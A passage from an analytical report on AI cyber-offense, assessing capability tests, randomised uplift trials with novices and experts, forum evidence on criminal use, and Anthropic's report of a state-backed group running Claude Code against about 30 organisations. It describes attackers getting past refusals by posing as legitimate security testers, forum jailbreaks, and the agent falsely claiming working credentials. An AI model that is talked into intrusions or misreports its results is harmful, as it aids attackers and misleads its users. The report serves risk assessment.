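- devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target from start to finish, given only a goal

Two flaws in V8 fall far short of the first condition. Zero Energy comes closer to the second, since AISI gave the models a goal without telling them how to reach it, but the router error means they didn't complete the attack from the outside. OpenAI initially wrote that it could not rule out the Critical level, which requires less evidence than showing that the model had reached it. The rating is best read as a decision about safeguards, informed by tests like these, rather than as a measurement.

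### Context, tools, training and computation

In 2023 OpenAI attributed GPT-4's weakness to its limited context window and to hallucination. The evidence that the context window mattered is mostly indirect. Fang's agent probably needed more text than the original standard model could hold, and Fang and colleagues suspected that context length still limited the agent's search for flaws. But none of these studies tested the same model with both a short and a long window, so it is unknown how much the longer window contributed.

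The evidence that tools helped is stronger, because Project Naptime changed the testing method and got far better results on the same problems. Tools could also plausibly help with hallucination, because an agent can run its code, detect errors caused by an invented detail and try again, which a model limited to chat can't do. Hallucination may therefore have become less of an obstacle in this work without becoming rare, though none of these tests measured it separately.

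Computation matters too. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens, about 200 times as many as an average run of Fang's agent. AISI's experiments confirm that models succeed more often with larger budgets. But computation can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in about a third of the time GPT-6 Astra took and at less than half the cost.

The remaining explanation is that training improved the models themselves. GPT-3.5 failed completely in the same agent that made GPT-4 successful, and GPT-5.6 Sol never solved the range that both Astra models solved every time. Better testing seems to explain much of how quickly the verdict on GPT-4 came to look too low. But it can't explain the progress from GPT-4o's 1% on professional challenges to Zero Energy, which probably came mostly from better models with more computation to use.

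## Do people attack more successfully with AI help?

AI help probably makes people somewhat more successful at attacks, at least if they are beginners, but the trials of chatbots were too small to show this reliably. In the two main trials, beginners with a chatbot did better at hacking exercises than beginners without one, but the differences could be due to chance. People with more technical skill gained little or nothing.

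Those chatbots gave advice while a person did the hacking. Agents that do the hacking themselves have since solved every exercise from the later trial, so its results are a poor guide to what a beginner could do now. The evidence on real attackers is less complete. Skilled groups have used AI to save labour, but so far there is little sign that unskilled criminals have become better hackers.

### Meta's trial on its own staff

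CyberSecEval 3, by Wan and colleagues, included a trial with 62 Meta employees, 31 of whom were experts in attacking systems. The other 31 counted as novices, but they had technical backgrounds and could use a Linux command line, so they knew far more than the average person.

Each participant spent an hour trying to take over a practice machine with a search engine. They then had an hour to take over a different machine with both the search engine and Llama 3 405B. The model ran in a chat window without moderation, and participants copied text between it and their terminal. Both machines were among the easier ones on Hack The Box, a site for practising hacking. Wan and colleagues divided each attack into four phases: scanning the machine, finding a weakness, getting in, and gaining full control.

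| | Novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Phases completed with AI | 39, against 32 without (22% more) | 6% fewer than without |
| Average time saved per phase | 9 min 12 s | 1 min 44 s |
| p-value | 0.34 | 0.75 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large in how quickly people completed phases if the AI had no effect. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant only if its p-value is below 0.05, and neither group's was close. The 22% gain amounts to seven extra phases among 31 people. None of the novices gained full control of a machine, with or without the model.

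Everyone used the AI second, so the trial can't separate the model's help from the benefit of an hour's practice. Participants started on the second machine five to ten minutes after finishing with the first. Wan and colleagues randomised which machine came first, which controls for one machine being easier but not for practice.

The pattern in the table could have appeared even if the chatbot had been useless. The novices would probably still have done better in the second hour, because they had just spent an hour learning how such an attack works. The experts had less to learn and may have been getting tired.

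The order could also have hidden a benefit from the AI. Some early sessions overran, so participants with meetings afterward may have rushed the AI stage. One participant let the model finish its long answers for the observers' sake, which slowed the work. Wan and colleagues acknowledge these problems, which they could have largely solved by having half the participants use the AI first.

The participants' own impressions were also a poor guide to how much time the model saved them. Of the 31 novices, 22 said they learned faster with the model, and as a group they reported a significant drop in mental effort. But how much people said the model helped them reach their goals had almost no correlation with how much time they saved (0.04, where 1 is a perfect match). People who say AI made them better at hacking may just have found the work less tiring.

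Neither of the main trials tested GPT-4. Meta's is probably the closest to a controlled trial of GPT-4's help to attackers, because it used Llama 3 405B, which performed broadly like GPT-4 Turbo in Meta's other tests. The trial gives no clear reason to reject the 2023 experts' low opinion of GPT-4 as a hacking assistant, but its evidence is too weak to confirm that opinion.

### RAND's randomised trial

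RAND, a nonprofit research institute, ran a better-designed trial for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on 157 participants, about half of them randomly assigned to use AI, so practice couldn't favour either group. The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants had eight hours to work through exercises on networks, operating systems and software vulnerabilities that together made up three complete attack chains.

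AI help generally had no significant effect on whether people completed a whole chain, at any skill level. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI, so the results on those chains can't show whether the chatbot gave no help or gave real help that wasn't enough to finish.

On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by an estimated 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. Novices gained most on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people some mix of basic skills and motivation to continue, rather than a boost at every step. If so, chatbots may do more to increase the number of people who try hacking and stick with it than to make each of them much more capable. Aguirre and colleagues therefore advise companies to prepare for more persistent attackers.

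Among participants who completed a challenge, novices finished 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants 1.4 times faster, though again neither result was statistically significant. These figures exclude everyone who failed. If AI enabled some weaker novices to finish, they probably finished slowly, so the 2.2 figure could understate the benefit to novices.

### Why "not significant" doesn't mean "no uplift"

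RAND's summary of the trial gives no margin of error for the 18 points. An invented example shows how wide such a margin can be. Suppose a trial has 40 novices without AI and 40 with it, and that 30% of the first group and 48% of the second complete an attack chain. The observed uplift is 18 points. The standard error of that difference is:

√(0.30 × 0.70 / 40 + 0.48 × 0.52 / 40) ≈ 0.107

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a margin of 21 points either way, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about −3 to +39 points. The interval includes zero, so the result is not statistically significant. But it also includes an uplift of 30 points, which would double the number of novices who succeed. The invented trial was too small to distinguish no effect from a very large one, so it doesn't show that AI made no difference.

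Researchers would need about 110 novices in each group, or 220 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true uplift from 30% to 48%. RAND had 157 participants across all skill levels.

Showing that novices gain more than skilled people is even harder. Suppose the same invented trial had two more groups of 40 technical people each, and they showed an uplift of 5 points. The gap between the two uplifts would be 13 points, with a margin of error of about 30 points either way. Aguirre and colleagues are therefore right to call their evidence on this "limited". Novices also seemed to benefit more in Meta's trial, but practice might explain that.

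The best reading of the RAND trial is that chatbots moderately helped novices with easy attacks, though this is very uncertain. The trial neither proves that the chatbots of 2025 were harmless nor establishes the 18-point difference as a real effect.

### What refusals did

Half of the RAND participants with AI had at least one request refused, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups. Aguirre and colleagues say this made participants less efficient. The trial may therefore understate how much the same models could help someone who gets past the refusals.

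Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime*, studied discussions on cybercrime forums and found that users seemed increasingly frustrated by refusals from late 2024 onwards. Jailbreaks became harder to find and usually worked for only a few days or a week. Some users ran open models on their own computers, where a jailbreak keeps working because nobody updates the model, but these models were slower and generally much worse.

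Hughes and colleagues, who are otherwise critical of the AI industry, conclude that safeguards are useful even though people can get around them, because the safeguards add enough cost and delay to discourage large-scale use. This reading is reasonable, but complaints on a forum can't show how many attacks the safeguards prevented.

### When the AI does the hacking

In the RAND trial, people used AI as a chatbot. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, using the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. It solved each challenge in under an hour, including those that almost no participant had solved in eight hours, and the total cost was less than $20.

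Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code could now solve these challenges without knowing anything about cybersecurity. Their main evidence is that their prompts contained no meaningful expertise and that they intervened only minimally, to deal with hung processes.

But researchers, not novices, ran the agent. They knew that every challenge had a solution, and they could recognise a hung process. A novice might give up too early, or believe the agent when it wrongly reports success. The retest is good evidence that using the agent takes very little skill, but weaker evidence about how often novices would succeed.

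RAND could settle this fairly cheaply by giving novices Claude Code and the harder challenges. The trial wouldn't need hundreds of people, because almost nobody completed the harder chains in 2025. If even 20 novices tried them with an agent and most succeeded, the result would be unlikely to be due to chance.

The retest has two smaller problems. One model saved time and money by using progress that a different model had already made on a target, so at least one attempt didn't start from scratch. Sperisen and colleagues treat this as a warning about real systems that are only partly repaired after an attack. The retest also changed both the models and the way of using them, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from each.

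Sperisen and colleagues go further and say it is reasonable to assume that unskilled novices can exploit many unpatched systems "very soon, if not now". This is plausible for systems that have published flaws and that nobody is monitoring. But the researchers acknowledge that the challenges had no active defenders and that AI may also be helping defenders. A real attacker also has to choose a target without knowing whether it has a usable flaw.

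Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that 73% of 120 AI-agent teams solved at least one challenge in Hack The Box's NeuroGrid competition, compared with 46% of 958 human teams. Teams were not randomly assigned to the two groups, so the gap may partly reflect who entered.

### What real attackers have done with AI

In February 2024, OpenAI closed accounts linked to five state-affiliated groups, two from China and one each from Iran, North Korea and Russia. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) describes mostly modest uses, such as translating, looking up public information, fixing code and writing simple scripts. Three of the groups also generated text probably meant for phishing, and the North Korean group used the models to understand published vulnerabilities. These tasks are close to those the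 experts had found GPT-4 good at in 2023.

OpenAI said the state-backed groups' activity was consistent with its earlier expert testing, which it said had found that GPT-4 offers "only limited, incremental capabilities" for malicious cyber tasks beyond what public tools without AI can do. This isn't strong confirmation, because OpenAI could see what the groups asked for but not necessarily what they achieved, and it could only describe the accounts it had caught. State-backed groups also have trained staff and their own tools, so their modest use of GPT-4 is little evidence of what a beginner might gain.

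The forum study is more relevant to beginners. Hughes and colleagues used keywords to select 97,895 threads started between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and December 2025. They analysed about 3,200 closely, and one researcher read more than 20,000 further discussions. They found no credible account of anyone using a language model to find a new vulnerability or to meaningfully improve malicious code. People who could already program found the models useful for ordinary coding, often in legitimate jobs or hobby projects. Beginners benefited little from them and mostly kept using ready-made scripts. AI made more difference in work that criminals had already automated, such as filling websites with junk text to earn advertising money, running social media bots and some romance scams.

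Posts on the forums had also advertised "Dark AI", chatbots supposedly built for crime. People claiming to have developed one well-known product admitted that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT".

Meta compared AI with a search engine and standard hacking tools, but a real beginner can also download a working attack script or pay somebody else to run the attack. The benefit of AI over those options could be much smaller than its benefit over a search engine.

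Hughes and colleagues later extended their sample to July 2026, bringing it to 175,290 threads. Use of Claude for coding grew rapidly on the forums from January, but still mostly for generic programming, and newcomers complained that they couldn't get anything useful out of it. This seems to conflict with RAND's claim about novices. RAND describes the abilities of models as of April 2026, so the three months or so that followed may have been too short for any effect to appear on the forums. It may also be that solving a prepared challenge was never the main obstacle to making money from crime.

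The study covers forums that anyone can join, so it misses private groups, and successful attackers have good reasons to keep quiet. Hughes and colleagues reply that if AI had made hacking easier, somebody would by now be selling tools or tutorials based on it. That is a good argument about beginners, who buy such products, but it is much less convincing about skilled groups that don't need to sell anything.

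*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes one such group, GTG-1002, which Anthropic says was sponsored by the Chinese state. In September 2025, Anthropic detected the group using Claude Code as an agent against roughly 30 organisations, and confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. The operators got Claude to cooperate by claiming to work for legitimate security firms and presenting the attacks as defensive testing.

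Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as the move from scouting to exploitation and the choice of data to take. In one typical sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. The group relied mostly on existing open-source tools and wrote code to connect them to Claude. Hallucination, one of the two weaknesses OpenAI had named in 2023, was still a problem. Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained login details that didn't work, or presented public information as an important discovery, so the operators had to check its results.

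Security professionals criticised the report as hard to verify. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes a consultant who complained that the report contained no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that defenders could look for in their networks. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the story, since it argues in the report that defenders should use AI, including Claude.

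Even if every detail is accurate, the 80 to 90% figure measures how much of the work the AI did, not how much more successful it made the attackers. Nobody knows how many of the 30 organisations the group would have broken into without AI. The case does suggest that an agent can save a skilled team a lot of work and let it attack more targets at once.

Anthropic adds that less experienced groups could now potentially carry out attacks on this scale. GTG-1002 is poor evidence for that, because it was a well-resourced group that built its own system for coordinating the agents and could check their output. RAND's retest is better evidence, though only for practice targets that nobody was defending.
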